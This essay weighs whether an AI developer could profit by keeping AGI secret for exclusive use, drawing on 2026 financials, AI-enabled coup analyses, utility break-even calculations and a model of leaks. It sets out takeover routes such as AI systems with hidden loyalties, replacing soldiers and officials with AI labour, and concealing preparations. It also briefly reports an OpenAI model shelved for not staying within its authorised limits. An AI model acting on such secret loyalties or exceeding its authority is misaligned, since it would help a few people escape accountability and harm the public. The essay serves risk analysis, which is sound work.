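| **Latest revenue** | $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate (unaudited) | $50 billion at an annual rate (company's claim to investors, reported by the press) |
| **Latest valuation** | $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion at the offer price, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion, November 2026 (unnamed sources) |
| **Latest funding** | $81.3 billion share offering and $26 billion private placement | About $11 billion, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion (unnamed sources) |
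| **Previous valuation** | $965 billion, May 2026 | $852 billion, March 2026 |

This money pays for the computers that AGI would need. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Tom's Hardware estimated that the company's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. According to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, published by Understanding AI, Anthropic's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such spending. Anthropic can't easily cancel most of the contracts. A company with no sales would have trouble persuading suppliers to sign them.

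By contrast, Anthropic already has the computers and could afford to stop selling access for four months, the length of a typical lead. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing. Four months without sales would cost it about $23 billion at the third-quarter rate, or 17 percent of those holdings. However, its customers would notice immediately, and many might not return.

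A company could keep selling its older models while it used AGI in-house, giving up only the extra income from selling access to AGI. That loss would grow as rivals' products improved. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but rose by only 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on Anthropic's models comparing badly with OpenAI's in practical use. If he is right, a company that sells weaker models than its rivals loses some of its growth within months but can still grow fast.

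The need for money is therefore a stronger objection to a project that goes secret early, with years of computing still to pay for, than to a company that sells openly until it is about to reach AGI.

### Whether investors would pay for a hidden model

People disagree about whether a company could raise billions of dollars without showing the public its best model. Optimists think it could give a few large investors a confidential demonstration and keep selling weaker systems to everyone else. It might also quietly offer limited access to firms that earn unusually high profits from each hour of skilled thinking, such as quantitative trading firms. Private capital has paid for enormous projects before they earned anything. The oil and gas companies behind Australia's Gorgon project spent more than $50 billion on it.

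Gorgon's owners knew how much gas they expected to extract and roughly what it would sell for. Investors in a hidden AGI would have less information, and they value AI companies largely by revenue and growth. Even though investors could see its sales, OpenAI had to reduce its latest fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. Confidential demonstrations would also let more people know the secret. A listed company that sold shares while concealing something as important as AGI would risk a fraud claim from the people who traded without knowing.

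Safe Superintelligence is a partial test of whether investors will fund an AGI developer that sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024, and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had a reported valuation of $32 billion, so investors will evidently back a famous researcher who has no product or revenue. But $3 billion is less than a twentieth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the next 12 months. Safe Superintelligence was also open about its goal, and its investors could hope for an eventual product and had no reason to think that the founders would keep the finished system for themselves.

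Investors don't seem to mind when a company announces it is holding a model back. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Hindustan Times reported that the company's shares still opened 34 percent above the offer price in November. Those investors were betting that Anthropic would eventually sell its best models, so their investment is little evidence that they would back a company that never would.

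### Models withheld in 2026

AI companies have already withheld several powerful models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access to a small set of customers and to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let the owners of important software repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase were among the partners. Anthropic decided who could use the model, but it shared the benefits with other companies.

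OpenAI published a mathematics model's results in October without releasing the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). This is the closest of the cases to exclusive use, because only OpenAI could choose which problems the model worked on. OpenAI gave the results away and got publicity in return, but a selfish developer with an equally good model for drug design or trading would have good reason to keep its results to itself.

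OpenAI cancelled a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is a poor reason to keep a model for private use, since a model that exceeds its authority can also do damage inside the company.

The companies may have had reasons beyond the ones they stated. A company can be sincerely worried about cyberattacks and still enjoy having a better model than its customers, and a large model may also be too expensive to serve widely. But each of these companies told the public that the model existed, or the press found out within weeks, and they kept selling other models in the meantime. So a developer can afford to keep a strong model off the market for a time, but making a living from it in secret is much harder.

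A successful secret project wouldn't appear on any list of announced models, so the lack of a known case isn't strong evidence that none exists. Accounts like Anthropic's wouldn't settle the matter either, because they combine training, research and internal use in one large category, and an outsider can't tell how much of the computing in it went into models the company intends to sell.

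## What exclusive use could add in political and military power

A developer can make money from AGI without keeping it exclusive, since it can sell access and still reserve chips for its own best uses. Political and military power is harder to share because it is relative to what rivals have. An AI adviser helps a politician little if an opponent has the same one, and a new weapon gives no advantage over an army that also has it. Selling access to everyone would destroy most of this advantage, so political and military power is the most likely gain that a developer could get from exclusive control but not from selling access.

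Power could also protect the other gains. The fortunes of Anthropic's founders depend on the state enforcing contracts and limiting taxes. Someone who controlled the state would not have to rely on others for that protection.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme form of this gain, a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*). Whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. A developer would have to overcome everything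 its opponents could use against it, including weapons that have nothing to do with AI.

Bostrom thought that a lead of months could be enough for the first machine to reach strong superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond any human's. A group with AGI would still have to reach superintelligence and then use it to gain control before its rivals could stop it. A four-month lead could be ample or nearly worthless, depending on whether those steps take four weeks or four years.

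In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that a leader could win even if AI improved gradually. He later added a note that the argument "made a big mistake". RAND describes a similar disagreement about whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance. One view is that rivals will invest and imitate until the lead erodes, with only the speed uncertain, while the other is that AGI might let the leader entrench its position permanently.

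In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Having the only nuclear weapons was evidently not enough to let the United States dominate the world. Its monopoly lasted four years after 1945, longer than any plausible lead in AGI, yet it did not even prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. American leaders had few bombs at first and little wish for another war, so a more ruthless government might have gained more.

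### Ruling without supporters

Control of a single country would be an enormous gain, and it requires much less than a decisive strategic advantage over the world. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could seize such control using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattack. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup.

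Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military coup in Ghana, after which discontent was so widespread that the new rulers eventually gave way to a more democratic government.

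AI labour could remove this dependence. A ruler who can replace unwilling soldiers and officials with machines doesn't have to persuade them, and a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. Exclusive access makes resistance even harder, because opponents have only weaker systems to help them notice what is happening and respond.

The ruler would also need fewer allies. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI could replace even the closest ones after a coup. A researcher who helped an executive take power therefore could not be sure of sharing it, so most of the gain might go to one person.

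The amount of labour available to the leader is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. Davidson and colleagues start with an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. They divide this by estimates for one human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human equivalents. These would work around the clock, almost five times the hours of an American employee, so they could do the work of about 5 million to 50 billion people.

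About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The low estimate is a quarter of that number, or 5 million workers, and the high estimate is 2,500 times that number. Davidson and colleagues consider the upper end more plausible, but even 5 million workers would be a huge addition to a narrow field such as weapons research. However, the calculation assumes computing power equal to about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which a project with nothing to sell would have trouble paying for.

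### Three ways AI raises the risk

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, which can reinforce one another.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Who is best placed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular loyalty** | AI workers openly obey one leader above the law or the institution | A head of state | Opposition from courts, legislators and the public |
| **Secret loyalty** | AI workers appear to serve an institution but serve someone else | An executive of an AI company | Discovery, perhaps years later |
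| **Exclusive access** | A few people have far stronger AI than anyone else | An AI company, or a government that takes charge of development | Rivals that catch up |

A secret AGI project would start with exclusive access, but Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether a head of state could take power with that alone. He thought the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to help the leader get loyal systems into the government and the armed forces. Without those systems, the argument that a takeover would succeed depends on more speculative claims about what a superintelligence could do with a small amount of physical equipment.

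A company would find that step harder than a president, who can claim legitimate authority over the armed forces and argue in public that their machines should obey the commander-in-chief. A company has no such claim, so it would have to hide any loyalty its systems had to it from its customers and many of its own staff. Even if that worked at first, someone might later discover the loyalty by examining an old copy of the system with better tests.

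There is also little precedent for a company seizing power in a rich country. The best-known historical cases involved rich American companies in very poor countries, as when a fruit company arranged a coup to protect its interests. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. He noted that such firms depend on soldiers to use what they make, and that armies buy from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons could remove the first safeguard, and a monopoly on the best AI could remove the second.

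### The 10 percent estimate

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". He thought it likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligence and that their chief executives would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that an executive would do something really egregious, or that the attempt would work technically. As a rough illustration, he gave two uncertain steps a 40 percent chance each, for a combined 16 percent, which he treated as close enough to 10. He wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a company or a head of state might succeed.

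A selfish developer would want to know how likely its own coup attempt would be to succeed. The 10 percent doesn't measure this, because it includes coups by anyone in the country and allows for the possibility that nobody tries.

Suppose companies account for half of the 10 percent, or 5 percentage points. An attempt would then succeed one time in five if there is a 25 percent chance that a company will try, but only one time in 15 if there is a 75 percent chance. Davidson's estimate is compatible with either, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim in their report about how many people would want to seize power this way.

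### Factories and nuclear weapons

Military equipment takes time to build, and until now raising a significant armed force has taken so many people that hiding it was almost impossible. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could contribute more thought to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots might eventually do the physical work. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after large-scale production. They acknowledge that robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

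The time required depends on how quickly an automated economy could grow. A group that starts with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity needs about ten doublings to match the rest of the world combined, assuming everyone else doesn't grow. That takes ten weeks if its capacity doubles every week, and two and a half years if it doubles every three months. In a January 2026 episode, Forethought researchers Davidson and William MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources might impose. Only growth near that weekly rate would fit within a lead of two months to a year. An AI company with many data centres but few factories would probably start with less than a thousandth of the world's capacity.

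A country would start from a stronger position than a company. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Forethought's analysis of economic growth, concludes that the country leading in AI could eventually produce more than 99 percent of global output, but only if it tried hard to outgrow the others. The analysis sets aside whether the others would intervene by force. A commenter on the LessWrong copy thought that even a small nation could manage it with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Avoiding attack or blockade would be hard for a country, and harder for a company whose data centres stand on some government's territory.

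Davidson is also unsure that one company could control the military equipment its AI helped to design. Armed forces would use hundreds of different systems, and they already check for sabotage by foreign spies. He told AXRP that keeping control of them all "might just turn out not to be doable".

Nuclear weapons are a separate obstacle, because a country can deter an attacker with far better AI as long as enough of its warheads would survive an attack. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes the uneasy peace between the United States and the Soviet Union to each side's fear of losing its own territory, even though each envied what the other had. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a major power with superintelligence might develop weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or prevent other countries from building powerful AI. They don't establish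 that a lead of a few months would be long enough to do either.

Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to doubt that a small group could dominate the world, but it does little to stop such a group from taking over a nuclear-armed country from within, because the new rulers would inherit the country's arsenal.

### Power has to be visible

Unlike getting rich, ruling a country can't be done in secret. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which explains military coups by soldiers' expectations. Soldiers generally don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they think will win, and a coup succeeds once enough of them believe it already has.

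This helps explain why small forces have sometimes been enough to seize power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Davidson and colleagues mention one in which 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. The rest of the army would have outnumbered them many times over if it had intervened. But a small force can succeed only when a great many people know what has happened, so a secret project could conceal its preparations but would have to reveal itself before anyone would obey it.

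Davidson and colleagues argue that a plan could stay concealed until quite late. When they wrote in April 2025, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and full automation of research would leave fewer employees who might expose a plan. They also think the most plausible scenarios begin with someone who wants only moderately more power. A company with a monopoly on AGI might legally acquire a growing share of the economy, and antitrust cases against it could take years. This route needs no sudden announcement, but such rapid growth would be conspicuous. It therefore works better as a reply to the objection about visibility than as a defence of secrecy.

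Some smaller political gains would be easier to hide. A group could use AGI to plan its lobbying or improve a candidate's campaign without telling anyone. Davidson and colleagues think the advantage might be large, but they aren't sure how far AI would surpass people at this work. Studies in which AI came close to the most persuasive humans surprised Davidson. He expected AI to take longer to become good at strategy because political plans give slower and less clear feedback than code or mathematics. A company on the commercial path could also use its best model for lobbying, so only part of this gain depends on secrecy.

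### Rivals a few months behind

The case for a company with a short lead depends heavily on how fast AI would improve after the company automated its research. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months as in three ordinary years, roughly the time between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If progress were that fast, a rival four months behind could be unable to compete.

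By the same estimate, there is a 60 percent chance that progress would be slower, perhaps too slow for a four-month lead to grow much before the rival reached AGI. Davidson and colleagues reply that a leader might use its early advantage to buy more chips or lobby for restrictions on competitors. Both would take time and attract attention. They also note that a government could gain a lead of many years by bringing AI development into one project. The state would then have the advantage, and the original developers might have very little.

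A weaker rival can still obstruct the leader, because detecting a takeover attempt, warning the government or protecting important computers may be easier than taking over a country. Davidson thinks a second independent developer would provide much of the available protection, because each company's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties. Both companies might be dangerous, and they might collude, but neither could count on being the only one with capable AI.

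### Restricted cyber models in 2026

After Anthropic decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, one commentator on AI governance concluded that the model made some kinds of coup more plausible, because a smaller group could now seriously disrupt computer systems. The commentator considered Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access, a useful precedent, though it also left a private company to decide which institutions deserved protection. On this view, the more immediate danger was that a few companies controlled who could use the best AI and who could defend against it, and that governments and political factions would increasingly try to influence those companies.

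The argument is one person's reading of a recent event, and a model that is good at breaking into computers is still far from one that could run a country. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also seems to have lasted only weeks. Still, the case suggests a different source of political influence from the one in the coup scenarios. Anthropic gained influence by openly choosing who could use its model, because companies that wanted access had to deal with it. A secret developer would have had the same technical ability but not this influence, because nobody would have known to ask for access.

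### What a selfish group could expect

Political power would be enormously valuable to a self-interested group, but its chance of gaining it is low and very uncertain. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the group's lead grows as fast as Davidson thinks possible. If it then has a one in four chance each of using its AI to gain real control and of overcoming the opposition once people notice, it succeeds 2.5 percent of the time. The last two numbers are invented. Someone who expects a slow acceleration would put the total much lower, and a group expecting a lead of several years could reasonably put it higher.

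A project already hiding its AGI for profit would take on more risk if it also kept open the option of seizing power, even if it planned to use that option only with a large enough lead. Preparing for a coup would be a serious crime, and would give insiders who had joined for the money a strong reason to expose the project. If the group then attempted the coup, it would have to reveal itself to the government, its rivals and the public, who would have good reason to unite against it.

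## What the gain is worth to a self-interested developer

Whether a secret project beats the commercial path depends on the size of the extra gain, the odds of getting it, and how much the developer values it.

### What developers would have anyway

A 0.1 percent stake in OpenAI is worth $1.25 billion before tax at the company's latest reported valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to Nairametrics, OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would have made the same stake worth $1.4 billion.

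People who join late can also get stakes approaching this size. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, joined in April 2024. At the time of the listing, he held almost 9.5 million shares and options, worth up to $790 million at the offer price, less the cost of exercising the options (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees own more than $10 million each, and that 600 early employees own more than $100 million. These estimates are rough because they come from an outside firm's model.

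Paper wealth can also be lost. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13 percent. The commercial path is also risky, though much less so than a secret project.

### The break-even probability

Economists use the word utility for how much an outcome is worth to a person. Let Ux be the utility of a successful secret project, Uc that of the commercial path and Uf that of a failed secret project. If the project succeeds with probability p, going secret has an average utility of pUx + (1 − p)Uf. Setting this equal to Uc and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

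p* = (Uc − Uf) / (Ux − Uf)

The numerator is how much worse failure is for the developer than the commercial path, and the denominator is how much worse failure is than success. If the commercial path is almost as good as success, the two are nearly equal, so the project is worth attempting only if it is almost certain to work.

Suppose a secret project brings one person $1 trillion if it succeeds and $1 million if it fails, while the commercial path brings $1 billion. Whether the secret project is worth the risk then depends on how much the person values additional money. With linear utility, every dollar is worth as much as the one before. With logarithmic utility, every tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same, so going from $1 million to $10 million is as good as going from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If utility is −1/wealth, each tenfold increase is worth only a tenth as much as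 the previous one.

These sums are illustrative, and assuming a $1 trillion prize favors the case for a secret project. Ten times the Medallion fund's trading profits would be only about $22 billion over four months, so the table also gives the break-even probability for a prize of that size.

| Utility | Break-even with a $1 trillion prize | Break-even with a $22 billion prize |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1% | 4.5% |
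| Square root of wealth | 3.1% | 21% |
| Logarithm of wealth | 50% | 69% |
| −1/wealth | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The logarithmic case is easy to check by counting zeros. A trillion has twelve, a billion nine and a million six, so the break-even probability is (9 − 6)/(12 − 6), or one half.

The project is well worth attempting for someone with linear utility but not nearly worth attempting for someone whose utility is −1/wealth. A larger prize does little to change this. Someone with logarithmic utility would need a prize of $10³⁶ to accept a 10 percent chance of success. If utility is −1/wealth, even an infinite prize would leave the break-even probability at 99.9 percent, because $1 billion already provides 99.9 percent of the possible gain in utility over $1 million.

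In all four cases, only the ratios between the outcomes matter. An engineer choosing between $10 million on the commercial path and a gamble that pays either $10 billion or $10,000 has the same break-even probability as the person in the example. People are therefore keener to gamble if they would lose a smaller fraction of their wealth by failing or multiply it by more by succeeding, and having less money doesn't by itself make them keener.

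Selling some shares first would leave a founder with more money if a secret project failed. Assuming logarithmic utility, a founder who would have $21 billion on the commercial path and $1 million after failure would need a 72 percent chance of winning $1 trillion to break even. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth roughly $280 million before tax. If a founder could keep that much after a failed secret project, the break-even probability would drop to 53 percent, though a court might take the money.

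Uncertainty about the commercial path also makes the gamble more attractive. Suppose the developer's stake is equally likely to be worth $2 billion or $100 million. The average is just over $1 billion, but with logarithmic utility the break-even probability falls from 50 to 44 percent, because the bad outcome hurts more than the good one helps.

### If failure means prison or death

A failed developer who still has $1 million is better off than most people. But hiding AGI from investors and the government could lead to something much worse, such as prison. If prison is as bad for someone with logarithmic utility as being left with $1, and every failure leads to prison, the break-even probability of success for the $1 trillion prize rises from 50 to 75 percent. If only a quarter of failures lead to prison, it rises to 60 percent.

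Prison also raises the break-even probability in the linear case. For a developer who considers it as bad as losing $10 billion, the probability is about 1.1 percent, eleven times what it was before. That is still low, so the threat of prison alone wouldn't deter a risk-neutral developer who thought the project had a fair chance of success.

Death is harder to express in money, but the formula also works with utilities. If death has a utility of 0, life on the commercial path has a utility of 1, and success would make life a quarter better than the commercial path, the developer needs an 80 percent chance of success. To justify an even chance of dying, success would have to make life twice as good as it would be with $1 billion, and it is hard to think of anything money could buy that would do that.

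People risk death when they drive cars and climb mountains, so they evidently don't regard it as infinitely bad. But they generally want compensation to rise more than proportionately with the risk. Someone who would accept a one in a million chance of death for $10 would probably not accept certain death for $10 million.

### How risk-averse people are

Economists often summarise a person's attitude to risk with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for linear utility, 0.5 for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/wealth. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) combines 1,021 estimates of the coefficient from 92 studies. All the studies inferred risk aversion from how people's spending over time relates to the returns on their investments.

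The published estimates of risk aversion are too high on average, because researchers and journals favour results that are statistically significant and have the expected sign. After correcting for this bias, Elminejad and colleagues put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. An earlier version of the analysis, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), found that the bias had inflated the mean about sevenfold in both fields. It also found that studies of shareholders tend to give much lower values.

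A developer would want even odds of winning $1 trillion on the economics figure, and near-certainty on the finance figures. But means are a poor guide to the boldest people in a company of several thousand, who are the most likely to propose a secret project. A developer with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.5 would accept a one-in-30 chance.

The estimates also mostly describe spending by households and whole economies, which is weak evidence of what someone with a billion dollars would do with a trillion. The extra $999 billion is probably worth less than logarithmic utility implies if the money is only for personal comfort, but it could be worth more if it is for buying companies or influencing elections.

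The behaviour of AI founders gives mixed evidence about their appetite for risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, notes that Anthropic's co-founders all quit OpenAI to start the company. That was a risk, but they had far less to give up then than they do now. In the offering, each sold only about 1.4 percent of their shares, leaving nearly all of that wealth in one company. A textbook risk-averse investor would diversify. However, a large sale by the founders might have alarmed buyers and lowered the price, so keeping their shares isn't strong evidence that they like risk.

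### Rank, power and a longer life

Wealth may be the wrong measure of the gain. In 2011, snarles listed selfish motives such as status and curiosity, none of which is proportional to money. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, another LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that above a certain salary, clever people care more about what they are working towards and how good their colleagues are. The commenter guessed that most top engineers would rather do good at Google for $150,000 than do harm for the government for $200,000.

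Someone who cares about rank can be more willing to gamble than the wealth figures alone would imply. If they only care about being the richest person in the world, the first billion is worth almost nothing to them, and even a slim chance at a trillion is attractive. But rank depends on other people knowing about it. A researcher who secretly built the first AGI could not accept a prize for it, and someone with a hidden fortune would rank below colleagues whose shareholdings are public. Curious researchers also have reason to prefer the commercial path, where they can study the system and discuss it with the rest of the field.

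Power over others often comes in thresholds, so its returns don't diminish steadily as those of money do. Holding 49 percent of a company's votes may be worth little if someone else holds the other 51. A person who only wants majority control and has no other way to get it gives up nothing by gambling, so the break-even probability is zero. Once they have a majority, they have nothing left to gain. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes, although a trust can appoint a majority of the board. Even so, their commercial path includes considerable power over one of the world's leading AI developers.

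Returns probably diminish again beyond these thresholds. Someone who runs a country can already command an army and rewrite the tax laws, so a second country would add less to their safety and comfort than the first did. But returns may not diminish for a ruler who enjoys domination for its own sake.

Some people may want power mainly because they fear what others would do with it. Another commenter on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* pointed out that everyone would prefer an AI that served only themselves, their friends and people they trust, and that they include more people as a compromise. A developer who believes this of rivals can't count on keeping a commercial fortune. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone else gains dominance and leaves the developer with $1 million, the break-even probability under logarithmic utility drops from 50 to 40 percent. But this fear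 favours secrecy only if a secret project would make the developer safer. A failed one would leave its members at the mercy of the same rivals, with fewer allies.

A longer life may be the most valuable thing AGI could offer someone who is already rich. But a publicly sold AGI could find the same life-extending treatments, and a billionaire could afford them. Exclusive control would mainly bring the treatments sooner, by roughly the length of the developer's lead, and only if testing didn't use up that time. Getting them sooner could be decisive for someone who is dying. For a healthy 35-year-old, the prospect of a longer life is more a reason for caution, since someone who might live for centuries has more to lose from a project that could get them killed.

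### Satiable and insatiable aims

Whether someone should gamble depends largely on whether their aims are satiable, meaning that a modest share of the world's resources would satisfy them. Good food, a safe home, excellent doctors and time with one's family all cost far less than $1 trillion. Suppose $1 million provides 90 percent of what a person could want from wealth, $1 billion provides 99 percent and $1 trillion provides all of it. If the person gives up $1 billion for a chance at $1 trillion and would be left with $1 million if they lost, the break-even probability of winning is 90 percent, because they are risking nine points to gain one.

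Someone with insatiable aims values each additional unit of resources about as much as the last, so their utility is close to linear. The aim might be altruistic, such as wanting as many people as possible to live good lives, or selfish, such as wanting to fill as much of the galaxy as possible with monuments to themselves. Philanthropy on an ordinary scale lies somewhere between such aims and personal spending. According to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*, each of the seven co-founders has pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropic causes, which is almost $17 billion for a stake of $21 billion. A donor would presumably support the most effective projects first, so the next $17 billion would do somewhat less good, but the returns would diminish far more slowly than those from spending it on houses.

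Shaping the far future is the extreme case, because the resources could include other stars. Suppose a commercial fortune would eventually buy a millionth of all future resources, and a successful secret project would secure half of them. Someone whose utility is linear in resources would accept a one in 500,000 chance of success. No developer can tell a probability that small from one ten times smaller, so the calculation is a poor guide to anyone's decision. But it shows why a person with insatiable aims might disregard the ordinary comforts of the commercial path.

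The share of the far future's resources that a commercial fortune could buy depends on rules that don't exist yet. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares several possibilities. If governments auction the resources, twice as much money buys twice as many stars, so a commercial fortune keeps its value. If they give all citizens equal shares, today's fortunes become a small fraction of total wealth. If they make the resources impossible to trade, the rich can at best use their money to gain political influence over how society uses those resources. A developer with insatiable aims therefore has a stronger reason to seek exclusive control if they expect equal shares than if they expect an auction.

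People may also be wrong about which kind of aims they have. Forethought warns that someone might sell a claim on future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later find many uses for it. When the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people quickly sold them for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. The sellers were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so their mistake was partly that they misjudged what the vouchers were worth. But a developer who considers $1 billion more than enough could similarly underestimate how much they would want once AGI had greatly increased what money can buy.

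### A guaranteed share

A risk-averse developer might do better by agreeing with rivals, before anyone has won, to share the gains. Forethought works through an example with the United States and China, and notes that the reasoning could also apply to companies, groups or individuals.

Suppose two countries each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1, or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. The gamble also yields about 5,000 units on average, so a country with linear utility would be nearly indifferent between the two. If utility is instead the base-10 logarithm of resources, winning is worth 4 and losing 0, for an average of 2. A guaranteed 100 units has the same utility, so 100 units is the gamble's certainty equivalent, one-fiftieth of what the agreement offers.

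The developer in the earlier example has a similar choice. If the developer has logarithmic utility, an even chance of $1 trillion or $1 million is worth the same as a guaranteed $1 billion. If rivals credibly offered the developer 1 percent of the trillion, or $10 billion, the offer would be worth ten times as much as the gamble.

The sides have less to bargain over when their odds are uneven. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share each side would accept instead of the gamble, and how much of the 10,000 units is then left to divide.

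| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Other side's minimum | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split if neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. Some agreement is always possible in principle, but a leader who is almost sure to win would demand almost everything.

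This gives both sides a reason to agree early. Suppose they start with even odds and expect news that will give one of them a 90 percent chance, but don't know which. They have 9,800 units to divide if they agree now, but 6,016 if they wait for the news, whichever side it favors. Forethought shows that the amount left to divide shrinks on average with any delay, even if one side is already well ahead.

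The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds, which is doubtful for people confident enough to try to build AGI. If each believed it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both. Overconfidence would therefore make a secret project more attractive and rule out the best alternative to it.

Someone with insatiable aims gains almost nothing from an even split, but could profit by insuring more cautious people. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. Each has an even chance of ending up with 100 units, if total resources are large, or 10, if they are small. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the good case, and she promises him 8 in the bad one. Her average rises from 55 to 66 units without her having to defeat anyone, and the certainty equivalent of his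 gamble rises from about 32 to 35.5. If such contracts were available, they would make the commercial path more valuable to both of them, which would raise the break-even probability of a secret project.

Enforcing these agreements could be difficult. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, which an insurer like Annie might need to do. A party to a larger agreement would want to break it once it was confident of taking everything. Forethought is more hopeful than not that countries could find a solution, for example by growing in step and retaliating against small violations, or by jointly building AI systems to enforce the terms. But growing in step only works if each side can see what the other has, and the technology for breaking away might be easy to build up in secret.

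Secrecy also delays bargaining, because a group that hid its AGI would have to reveal it before anyone would bargain for a share. By then it might consider itself 99 percent certain to win and demand more than nine tenths of everything. Its rivals would be better off accepting than losing, but only if they believed those odds and had no way to stop the project.

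## What it costs to prevent leaks and theft

A secret project can fail even if no rival builds AGI independently. It loses its secrecy if someone leaks that it exists, and it loses exclusive control if someone steals its model weights or research methods.

The chance of a leak depends mainly on how many people know the secret and for how long, while the chance of theft depends more on who wants the weights and how capable they are. Protecting against one can make the other more likely. Guards, auditors and security engineers make theft harder, but some of them have to know what they are protecting, which increases the number of people who know the secret.

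### Grimes's model of leaks

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes built it to show that huge scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed, but it also applies to any other secret that many people share. He assumed that every insider has the same small chance p of leaking the secret in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak exposes everything. He left out discovery by outsiders.

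In the plainest version of this idea, N insiders all stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt), so the chance of exposure is:

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

The risk depends only on the number of insiders (N) multiplied by time (t), so 300 insiders over four months pose the same risk as 100 over a year. People who leave the project still count as insiders because they still know about it.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for p.

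| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
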